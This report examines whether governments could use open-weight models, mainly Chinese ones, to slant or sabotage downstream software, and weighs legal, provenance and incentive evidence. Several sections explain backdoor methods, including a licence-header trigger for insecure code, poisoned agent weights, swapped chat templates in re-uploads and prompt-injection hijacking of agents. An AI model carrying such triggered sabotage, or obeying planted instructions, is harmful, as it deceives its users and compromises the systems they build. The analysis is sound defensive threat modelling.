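# Open-weight AI models as a channel for state influence over software: threat models and evidence

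## What open-weight models are and how they end up inside other software

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run it. Software companies build these models into chatbots, coding tools and customer-service systems, often without dealing with the developer. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so officials and researchers have begun to ask whether a government with power over a developer could use a published model to influence or weaken software built on it. The same question applies to any state with power over a model developer.

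### What developers publish and what they keep

A language model predicts text. A tokenizer cuts a passage into short pieces, and the model runs them through a long series of arithmetic operations to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the output fits the examples. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes weights as the parameters that determine what a model outputs in response to an input.

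*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of its architecture (how its computations are arranged), and enough code to run it on any input. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers "open-weight" to "open source", a looser term that the press and many companies use both for these models and for models whose training data and code are also public.

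Developers who withhold their training data and code also say little about them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation of 27 open-weight releases against 24 indicators of disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The average score was about 5 and the best was 10. Most releases stated the amount of pretraining data, but none gave access to the training code or enough information for an outsider to replicate the data. DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, scored 6 for its early releases and 3 for the latest one in the sample. A low score indicates thin documentation and is not evidence of wrongdoing. The same audit included 14 releases whose developers do publish data and code, and these scored between 14 and 18.

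The missing data would matter less if people could read weights as they read source code. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that checks a password or sends a file, because a programmer wrote it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) explains that models instead encode behaviour learned from data and optimization, not explicit human logic. A tendency to favour one supplier, or to write careless code on certain subjects, would be spread across a great many numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

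A reviewer can still run the model, watch what it does and measure what happens inside it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this independent scrutiny as an advantage over closed models, but concedes that the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) argues that users cannot know which biases or preferences training put in, because developers are only partly open about their data. That is slightly too strong, since testing does uncover some of them, though it cannot show that none remain.

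Some older model file formats also allow an attacker to hide ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it does not protect against malicious behaviour that a model has learned.

### From the lab to the product

Suppose a lab publishes a model on Hugging Face, a widely used model hub (a public site for downloading models). The file is too big for most computers, so a volunteer compresses it by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) and uploads the smaller file under another name. A software firm downloads that copy and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the firm's own support tickets. The firm builds the result into a help-desk product and sells it to a hospital, whose staff see the firm's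 brand and have no reason to think about the lab. The product is an example of downstream software, which contains a model made by someone else or code that such a model wrote.

| Link in the chain | Who can change the model | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains and publishes it | The lab, through its choice of data and training methods | The lab sees everything; outsiders can study and test the weights |
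| A volunteer compresses and re-uploads it | The volunteer, before posting the file | Anyone can test the copy, but few can confirm that it matches the original |
| A firm fine-tunes it and builds a product | The firm | The firm can test the weights and knows its own examples, but not the lab's data |
| A customer uses the product | Normally only the firm, through updates | The customer sees what goes in and what comes out |

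People who run models on their own computers typically use compressed copies made by volunteers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 198 usable repositories among the 200 most-downloaded on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded the software environment in which the compression ran, so an outsider could not repeat the compression from the recorded inputs and get the same file, bit for bit. By contrast, more than 96% of the conventional software packages in Debian, a free operating system, pass a comparable rebuilding test.

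The zero reflects missing records and is not evidence of tampering. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the repositories, they could rebuild seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. Digital signatures cannot show that a copy is faithful, because they prove only who published it, and a dishonest publisher can validly sign a doctored copy. An exact rebuild would not protect against the lab itself either, because a faithful copy of malicious weights would pass the test.

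A model can also acquire another model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so the Llama-based ones combine an American base model with reasoning patterns from a Chinese one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls a model derived only if it inherits another model's weights. For questions of influence, it is more useful to count any model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation.

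Few people keep track of this descent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million Hugging Face models, of which 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name their training datasets. Some of the rest have no base model to name, so the first figure does not show how many models have a hidden origin. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of those who publish models and 31.4% of those who build on them said they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The survey had just 145 respondents out of more than 2,500 invitations, but the people who ignored it were probably no more diligent. In the example above, a firm that checks only a model's immediate parent would find the volunteer and might never find the lab.

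### Three ways of using a foreign model

A company can use a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own app or its API, which lets other programs send requests to the model online. DeepSeek then receives everything users type and can change the model at any time.

It can instead rent the same weights from a cloud provider that hosts them. The host then receives the data and decides which version of the model runs. Customers have limited means of checking which one it is. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites research that found tests based on a model's outputs to be unreliable when a host substitutes a compressed or partly different model.

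Or the company can run the weights on its own machines. Then it does not have to send data to anyone, and the model stays the same until the company replaces it.

Most official warnings concern the developer's own service. Germany's data protection authority objected to DeepSeek's app because it transfers users' data to China, Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. Ferrari (2026) observes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that all these measures target the flow of data to servers in China, and that a model on the user's own hardware creates no such flow. In July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), rated the threat from DeepSeek's products as "High", citing weak data protection, the kinds of data the company collects, and Chinese laws that give state authorities access to that data. It exempted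 DeepSeek's open models when they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers.

Data privacy depends on who runs the server, but a model's behaviour comes with its weights wherever they run. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, is therefore right about privacy but not about behaviour when she argues, according to Semafor, that safety depends on who owns and operates the server and not on who made the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own servers and still found political censorship. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* treats this as a sign that the censorship is in the model and not in a filter on the online service. Security specialists interviewed for ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* likewise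 say that hosting a model oneself reduces the privacy risk but leaves the model's biases and technical flaws in place. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) does not separate the two problems and puts downloadable models and online services from Chinese companies into a single inquiry.

Running a model locally does not by itself isolate it from the internet. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of a Czech university, notes that even a local model can send web requests unless someone controls its outside communication. The software around the model makes these connections, since the weights are only numbers. This software matters most when it turns the model into an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending network requests. Hall, in *China’s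 open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Hanna Foerster, who attributes much of the danger to this surrounding software. Agents are also exposed to hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them when it reads the text. A company that gives a locally run agent access to its files and an open internet connection loses part of the protection it gained by hosting the model itself.

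### Backdoors, triggers and supply-chain attacks

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a word, a date or the identity of the user. For example, a model with a backdoor could normally write sound code but leave security holes when a request names a certain company. Press reports about Chinese models often use "backdoor" in its broader everyday sense of any secret way into a system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its guide to attacks on machine learning that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would make people suspicious. It also cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by downstream users.

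A supply-chain attack harms a target through a component that the target obtains from someone else, such as a maliciously designed model offered for others to build on. The attacker need not be the lab that developed the model. Ferrari separates behaviour that comes from training, which is the responsibility of whoever chose the data and the content rules, from tampering that happens afterwards as people copy, compress and fine-tune the weights. If a file bearing a Chinese model's name is poisoned, the Chinese developer may have had no part in it.

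A model can behave badly without anyone having attacked it. Deliberate weakening means intentionally making a model perform worse or less securely for some users or tasks. Unintended weakening looks the same from outside but is a side effect of training. Testers look for both by changing a cue, the words in a prompt that say who the user is or what the work is for, while keeping the task identical. If the answers get worse, the test shows that the model behaves badly, but does not show whether anyone intended it. Similarly, planting a backdoor in a laboratory shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out on a released model. Establishing intent would require evidence about people and decisions, such as internal instructions or the training data, and developers of open-weight models seldom publish either.

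### What "state-linked" can mean

A developer is state-linked if a government owns part of it, funds it, directs it or can legally compel it. These relationships differ greatly. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that, among Chinese companies, Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and had money from state entities and large technology firms. They described Moonshot AI as a private startup whose backers included Alibaba and Tencent, and Alibaba's own model unit as part of a publicly traded group. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund and seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support.

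All of them are exposed to Chinese law and politics, to which NÚKIB says DeepSeek is "fully subject". This exposure is DeepSeek's main publicly documented link to the Chinese state, though it may matter more than a state shareholding would. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions. However, nearly every developer is subject to some state's laws, so legal exposure alone does little to distinguish them. In January 2026, for example, a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it. An order to produce records is very different from an order to alter a model, and a Chinese authority's access to stored data likewise does not imply any power to plant behaviour in weights.

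Most of the evidence on all these questions concerns Chinese models, partly because they are the obvious ones to test. The strongest open-weight releases since 2025 have come from Chinese labs, and according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, Chinese models made up seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in August 2026. Government priorities have also influenced which models are tested. In 2025 NIST, the parent body of CAISI, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and, in 2026, DeepSeek's V4. CAISI uses the American models in this work as a reference for measuring the Chinese ones. A flaw found in a Chinese model can therefore be called specific to Chinese models only if the same test was run on other models and did not find it.

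## The ways a government could use an open model against the people who build on it

The November 2026 report from the House inquiry into Chinese models warned of growing security risks that ordinary testing might miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found this part of the report vague and said that any AI system might have risks that are hard to detect. The complaint is fair, because nobody can test such a warning until someone specifies who would do what, with what access, and what an investigator would then find.

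*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) separates the Chinese government's direct use of AI from the advantages it gains as Chinese models spread, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) names four dangers: poisoned supply chains, collection of users' data, help for criminals and other attackers, and economic displacement. Two of these are less relevant to companies that build on open models, because data collection happens mainly through the model developer's own online service, and the victims of criminals may never have built anything on the model. Seven threats can reach a company through a model that it downloads and runs itself.

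| Threat | Who acts, and with what access | Effect on downstream software | Needs a trigger? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Political slant | The lab, through its training data and fine-tuning | Chatbots and summaries favour or omit what the state wants | No, the topic is enough | Consistent differences from other models on the same questions |
| 2. Less secure code or advice for chosen users | The lab, or an outsider who gets examples into its training data | Products acquire security holes | Yes, a sign of who the user is | More flaws with the sign than without it, over many runs |
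| 3. Backdoored agent | The lab, or anyone who retrains and redistributes the weights | The agent leaks data or sabotages work | Yes, usually a rare one | The harmful action appears with the trigger and not without it |
| 4. Malicious code in the model's files | Anyone who can publish a file that others download | The attacker's program runs on the victim's computer | No, loading the file is enough | The code itself, which an analyst can extract and read |
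| 5. General weakness | The lab, by choice or neglect | Agents obey instructions planted by any attacker | No | Attacks succeed more often than on comparable models |
| 6. Dependence | The state, through export rules, or the lab, through licences and release decisions | Products lose access to new versions or face new terms | No | A change of terms or an end to releases |
| 7. Tampered re-upload | A third party with an account on a model hub | Any of the effects in rows 1 to 5 | Optional | A difference between the copy and the original |

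The last column does not cover intent, which is much easier to establish for some threats than for others.

Intent is easiest to show for political slant, because China's rules are public. Remler cites 2023 measures that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". A lab that trains a model to comply is obeying a law about speech in China, but if it publishes the same weights for everyone, foreign users get that model too. Showing that the government also wanted to influence foreigners would require other evidence.

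Insecure code is harder to trace to its source. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), an early study of attacks on code-completion tools, covers both attackers who alter a model's weights and weaker ones who can only add files to the public code repositories that developers train on. Even if someone proved that a Chinese model contained planted behaviour, an outsider could have planted it by poisoning the lab's training data.

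*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attack on agents in which the attacker poses as an ordinary model provider and releases backdoored weights for others to build on. The attack works if the backdoor survives the victim's fine-tuning on clean examples. A trial period offers little reassurance because an attacker can install a payload in an agent weeks before the payload executes (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*).

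Neither file scanners nor the SafeTensors format protects against a backdoor in the weights. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a backdoor is indistinguishable from any other capability until its trigger appears. Its one drawback for the attacker is that it looks deliberate. If a model sends files to a particular address whenever a particular phrase appears, few people will believe that it learned to do so by accident.

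A model may be generally insecure without anyone having planned it. Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models. Neglect could produce this result as easily as intent. General insecurity is also a poor weapon, because criminals and rival governments can exploit it as easily as the state that tolerated it, including against that state's own companies.

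Unlike the other threats, dependence involves nothing hidden. Cheung and Wang (2026) observe in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall published weights or track the copies. A government therefore cannot take back a model that a company has already downloaded, but it can stop the next release. By the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and a Chinese legal scholar had proposed that technology bearing on national security should in principle stay closed. Remler describes a subtler kind of leverage, in which the developer of a widely used model could share or withhold the information that chip makers need to run it efficiently.

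The motives under discussion in China include keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, so an end to open releases would not by itself prove an attempt to coerce foreign users. An investigator would want to see a demand attached to the cut-off. A cut-off is also not certain. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted one since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. Other countries could use the same leverage, and Daniels and Dohmen (2026) examine how both American and Chinese developers use open models to gain influence in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*.

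A third party who re-uploads a model can add a backdoor without changing its weights. GGUF files usually include a chat template, a short script that formats each conversation before it reaches the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack in which someone downloads such a file, replaces the template with a malicious one and posts the result on a hub. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the victim's systems, and the backdoor affects everyone who uses a product built on the file.

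An investigator can expose a doctored template by comparing it with the lab's original, but altered weights are harder to check. Comparing them with the original weights could reveal the small edits tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), but might not reveal other kinds. Hugging Face offers digital signing for models, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that few publishers use it and that no standard integrity check works across hubs.

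### The argument for deliberate weakening

Insecure code for chosen users and backdoored agents are the threats that cause most alarm, and a government would have to bring them about on purpose and in secret. The argument that one might do so through its own country's labs has five premises:

1. The state can get a lab to act.
2. The lab can train the behaviour into a model.
3. The behaviour survives what users do to the model, such as fine-tuning and compression.
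4. The model reaches targets worth attacking.
5. The state expects to gain more than discovery would cost it.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If five independent premises each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. These premises are not fully independent, since a state convinced of the gain would try harder to make the others true. Even if all five are true, they show only that a government has a reason to act.

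Law and precedent help show whether a state can direct a lab. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Communist Party. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, but it is less clear that this includes sabotaging their own products. In laboratory experiments, researchers have repeatedly planted such behaviour in models and tested whether it lasts.

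Adoption figures are only a rough guide to whether a model reaches valuable targets. They leave out much of the use on private servers, as Uren notes of OpenRouter's billing records. They also don't track where code goes after a model writes it. Remler points out that code a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

There is no comparable body of evidence on whether a government would gain more than it lost by using an open model this way. Judging that requires reasoning about incentives, which is easier with a concrete case.

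### A licence header as the trigger

Suppose a contractor maintains the online staff directory of a US government agency. Every code file begins with a licence header, a comment giving the software's owner and terms of use, and the header names the agency. A developer asks a coding agent built on a foreign open-weight model to add a search box, without saying who the work is for. But the agent opens the existing files to make the change, so the header becomes part of the model's input.

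Suppose someone has trained the model to treat the agency's name as a trigger. Ordinarily the model writes code that keeps whatever a visitor types separate from the commands sent to the database. When the header is present, it sometimes writes code that pastes the visitor's text straight into a command. The search box works either way, but the unsafe version lets a visitor read or alter the records by typing in database commands. Programmers often make this mistake, which allows an attack called SQL injection, so a reviewer who spotted it would probably suspect haste.

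The idea of the header comes from Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, who told Fox News that agents will increasingly receive such identifying context automatically. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, ran tests in which it told Chinese models that the user worked for a government agency. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that a real official would be unlikely to write such a prompt. A header in the files partly answers this objection because it gives the model that information without the user having to write it.

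Schuster and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack in 2020, noting that copyright notices can identify a company's files. They trained code-completion models on two sets of doctored examples. Files in one set had text typical of the target near the top and an insecure line further down. Files in the other set lacked that text and had a secure line in the same place. The models learned to make the insecure choice only for the target. In an attack on a tool based on GPT-2, an early language model, the probability of a weak encryption mode being the top suggestion rose from 0 to 73% in the targeted repository. In other repositories, the tool almost never suggested it first.

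To look for such a trigger in a released model, a tester would give it the same task with the agency's header, with another organization's header and with no header. One run of each would reveal very little. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* explains that a single run per prompt yields one sample from the range of answers the model might give. If 5% of answers were normally flawed and the agency's header raised this to 15%, one run with the header and one without would both produce clean code about 81% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 140 runs of each version.

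Even if the trigger works, the flaw still has to get past code review and automated scanners. The foreign government then has to find the search box and be able to reach it. A company that treats its models' output as untrusted, as DoorDash told the House committees it does, has a better chance of catching the flaw first.

### Whether it would pay

The state's calculation can be written as a rough inequality. Planting a weakness pays if

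G − H > D + (d × a × L)

Here G is the expected gain from the planted weakness, and H is what the same effort would have gained through ordinary hacking. D is the expected harm to the state's own users. The chance that someone finds the behaviour is d, the chance that others then blame the state is a, and the loss that would follow is L. Nobody outside a government can quantify these terms, but the main objections to the argument each concern one of them.

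Publishing weights raises d because downloaded copies remain as evidence on other people's disks, and anyone who invents a better detection method in five years can apply it to today's files. The operator of an online service, by contrast, can withdraw a suspicious behaviour before investigators get a copy.

A model's files show what it does but not why, so a government could blame deliberate sabotage on poor training. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson et al., 2015) lists this kind of deniability among the qualities a saboteur wants. It gives the example of a maintainer of the Debian operating system who, in 2006, removed some lines of code that a debugging tool had flagged and accidentally made the system's encryption keys easy to guess. Nobody noticed for almost two years. A saboteur could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

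Chinese labs could offer a similar explanation. Heim finds it "pretty implausible" that they deliberately planted the triggers found in Booz Allen's tests, and suspects a side effect of training the models to follow the party line. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) concedes that there is no proof of intent. A lab would blame poor training whether or not it had planted the triggers, so that claim is not evidence either way.

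Deniability protects a government from sanctions better than it protects a lab from losing customers, because customers can leave without deciding who was to blame. Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor has since told the House committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Labs have a lot to lose. A product director at Zhipu, quoted by Cheung and Wang, said the company can enter the American market only by publishing its weights, because people there do not accept its online service. If the House report is right that Beijing is deliberately cultivating foreign dependence on Chinese models, the state would lose too, because a proven backdoor would drive foreign users away.

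Another objection is that Chinese organizations run the same models, which raises D. Remler cites procurement records showing that the Chinese military is increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units are starting to use them for intelligence work. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese government and financial users value open weights because they can run them offline on classified data. A narrow trigger would spare most of these users, since few files in a Chinese ministry carry an American agency's licence header, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger could put it in a document for a Chinese AI agent to read. The state could give its own users a clean version, but then more people would have to know why they needed it.

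A backdoor in offline weights is also hard to control, which lowers G. A hacker inside a network can look around, change plans or stop, but an attacker who trains a backdoor has to choose the targets and conditions months ahead and may never learn whether it worked. Agents make up for some of this by gathering context themselves, which lets the backdoor respond to its surroundings without any message from outside. If the agent can browse the web, an attacker could also place the trigger on a page it is likely to read. An agent with no outside connection could still sabotage work, but it could not send data back to the attacker.

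Ordinary hacking is getting easier. Remler mentions an Anthropic report on a probably Chinese attacker who used the company's own model to run an almost fully automated campaign. Accidental flaws are also plentiful. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days that July, and that AI tools had probably found them. A government with access to so many existing flaws gains less from planting new ones. Still, victims install a planted weakness themselves, perhaps in places that hackers struggle to reach, and it could make a later break-in easier.

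The replies to these objections conflict. A narrow trigger protects domestic users and is hard to find, but it is hard to explain away as an accident. Political training might plausibly make a model careless whenever the US government comes up, but it would not explain carelessness triggered by one contractor's copyright notice. A government that wants deniability would therefore do better with a broad trigger and an ordinary-looking flaw. But testers think of broad triggers first, and any hacker can exploit an ordinary flaw. Schneier and colleagues contrast the Debian bug, which anyone could use, with an alleged American backdoor in a random-number standard, which worked only for the holder of a secret number. A model could write code with a weakness of the second kind, but nobody would mistake it for carelessness.

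In peacetime, the final premise is most plausible for a mild weakening tied to a broad category such as foreign government work. It is much less plausible for a dramatic backdoor in a lab's flagship model, because discovery could ruin a national industry and the gain is uncertain. During or shortly before a war, a government would care less about the foreign market and might gain more from a single act of sabotage.

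A government that wanted a strong backdoor in peacetime would risk less by tampering with a popular model and re-uploading it from an anonymous account than by using its own labs. If someone found the backdoor, the government would lose little more than the account. It would not need its own AI industry, and it could choose another country's model, whose developer would then probably get the blame.

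## What governments can demand of developers, and what they say they want

Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers over AI developers, and official policy encourages the spread of Chinese open models. The published rules cover what a service may show the Chinese public, what help intelligence agencies may request, and whom a company must tell about software flaws. None mentions altering a product for foreign users. The claim that Beijing could order a lab to do so therefore depends more on whether a Chinese company could refuse than on any specific legal provision.

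### Rules on what a model may output

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, equality and patriotism. Its specific prohibitions matter more in practice, and they bar services from generating content that incites separatism or subversion of state power, endangers national security or damages the country's image.

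Article 4 also requires steps to prevent discrimination, including by nationality, when choosing training data and optimizing models. A model trained to write worse code for Americans would seem to violate this article, which critics cite as evidence of state control. But the article may not apply to such a model, because Article 2 limits the regulation to services offered to the public in mainland China.

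A lab that published weights only for foreign users would therefore have no clear duty under the measures to make its models politically compliant. But the best-known Chinese labs also run chatbots in China. They can filter the chatbot's answers, train the model to comply (which also affects anyone who downloads it), or both. A 2024 technical standard pushes them towards training, because developers following it must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political offences.

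The House Select Committee on China (2025) concluded that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". The law requires political control of content in China, but it does not require developers to hide that control or extend it to users abroad.

Article 19 also requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms. Chinese officials could therefore know far more about how a lab made a published model than the foreign users who build on it.

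### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help, while Article 8 requires them to protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. The law does not define assistance, so it is unclear whether it includes changing a product.

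In 2018, the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, acting for the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei, told the US telecoms regulator that Chinese law does not empower the government to make a company plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that this missed the point, since no independent court would protect a company that received an improper order. Both could be right, because a company may be unable to refuse an order even if the government has no legal authority to give it.

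American critics usually illustrate the danger with examples of espionage or data transfer. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at a House hearing that Chinese law could compel companies to cooperate with state intelligence, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of China AI, robot threat*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, said that Chinese AI companies could hand over data collected from American customers, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. One employee with database access may be enough to hand over records. Training hidden behaviour into a major model would probably take more people and time, so it would be harder to keep secret.

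Democracies claim some comparable powers. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped it after finding another way into the phone. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The press found out within weeks, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain. Australia's 2018 law lets agencies demand technical changes but forbids them to require a "systemic weakness". No Chinese company has publicly fought an intelligence order as Apple did, which could mean such orders are rare or that companies do not dare to resist.

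### Reporting software flaws to the state

A 2021 regulation requires companies that supply network products in China to report security flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. It also restricts what researchers may publish before a fix exists and bars them from giving undisclosed details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In 2023, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced a route from the ministry's database to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

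In November 2021, an Alibaba cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud unit for six months because the unit had not promptly told the ministry as well. The case shows that the state can punish a leading AI developer over how it handles security information, though the sanction was mild and had nothing to do with planting a flaw.

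AI models are now good at finding such flaws. Z.ai (Zhipu) had kept a public list of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model. According to Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the company has removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases. That could give intelligence officers early access to unfixed flaws.

The 2021 regulation was written for conventional software, and it is unclear whether it covers a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions. Colville adds that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. US federal law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either.

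### What Beijing wants from open models

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its policy on open models in August 2025 in a plan to spread AI through the economy. It called for open-source projects and development tools with "international influence", and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to them. The Republican chairs of two House committees cite the phrase "international influence" in their report of 20 November 2026, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, and allege that Beijing wants lasting dependence on Chinese technology. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers' words are stronger evidence for the allegation than the cabinet's, although a state academy's analysis is not government policy.

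The chairs wrote in an earlier letter to the maker of Cursor that Beijing had been "explicit" that the global distribution of open-weight AI serves its strategic interests (quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*). That is a fair description of the policy. President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", though The Wire China (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

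Commercial motives also explain much of the openness. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that Chinese labs rushed to catch up after ChatGPT appeared, and that many first built on Meta's open Llama model. Publishing weights then won them users abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's leaders as seemingly surprised by the success of DeepSeek's R1. That account is hard to reconcile with a plan the leadership directed from the start. The government may have adopted a strategy that the companies had already found.

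There is also an industrial motive. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make AI cheap to deploy in Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots.

### State money and the allegations about Zhipu

The House chairs allege that leading Chinese developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Cheng (2026), writing in the state newspaper China Daily, confirmed part of this, reporting that Moonshot had gained several state-backed investors, including a Beijing AI fund and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile. Describing Moonshot as a private startup backed by large technology companies was accurate enough in 2025 but is now incomplete.

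WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese business ownership, traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, some of them through several layers of ownership. Moonshot's founder holds 51.8% of the same company, and DeepSeek's founder holds 81.6% of DeepSeek. These holdings are not evidence that the state runs either lab, though a small state shareholder can have influence that ownership records don't capture. The size of state subsidies is also uncertain. MERICS (2025), a German institute that studies China, found that AI models received less direct state support than other layers of the AI industry, such as chips.

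The most serious allegation about a single developer concerns Zhipu. The House report has an annex on the company and the Cyberspace Force, the branch of the Chinese military that runs cyber operations. World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language account of a CNN investigation, relays the central claim that people linked to a military hacking unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. The US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in 2025. The company says that decision has no factual basis.

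Anyone can download Zhipu's open models, so a military unit would not need to visit the company's offices to use them. Repeated visits, if they happened, would suggest a closer relationship, such as technical support or custom work, but would not show that the visitors asked for changes to the published weights. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report relied partly on classified briefings. Outsiders cannot check that part of the evidence.

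### Signs that Beijing may restrict releases

In October 2026 the Chinese government turned its private discussions about limiting foreign access into a written proposal. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

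- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimated that no released Chinese model met the first test as of October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing power needed to meet it. Four models met the second test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The third test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough to qualify.

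Future models will exceed these thresholds more often. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that the draft exempts anything already public, which gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

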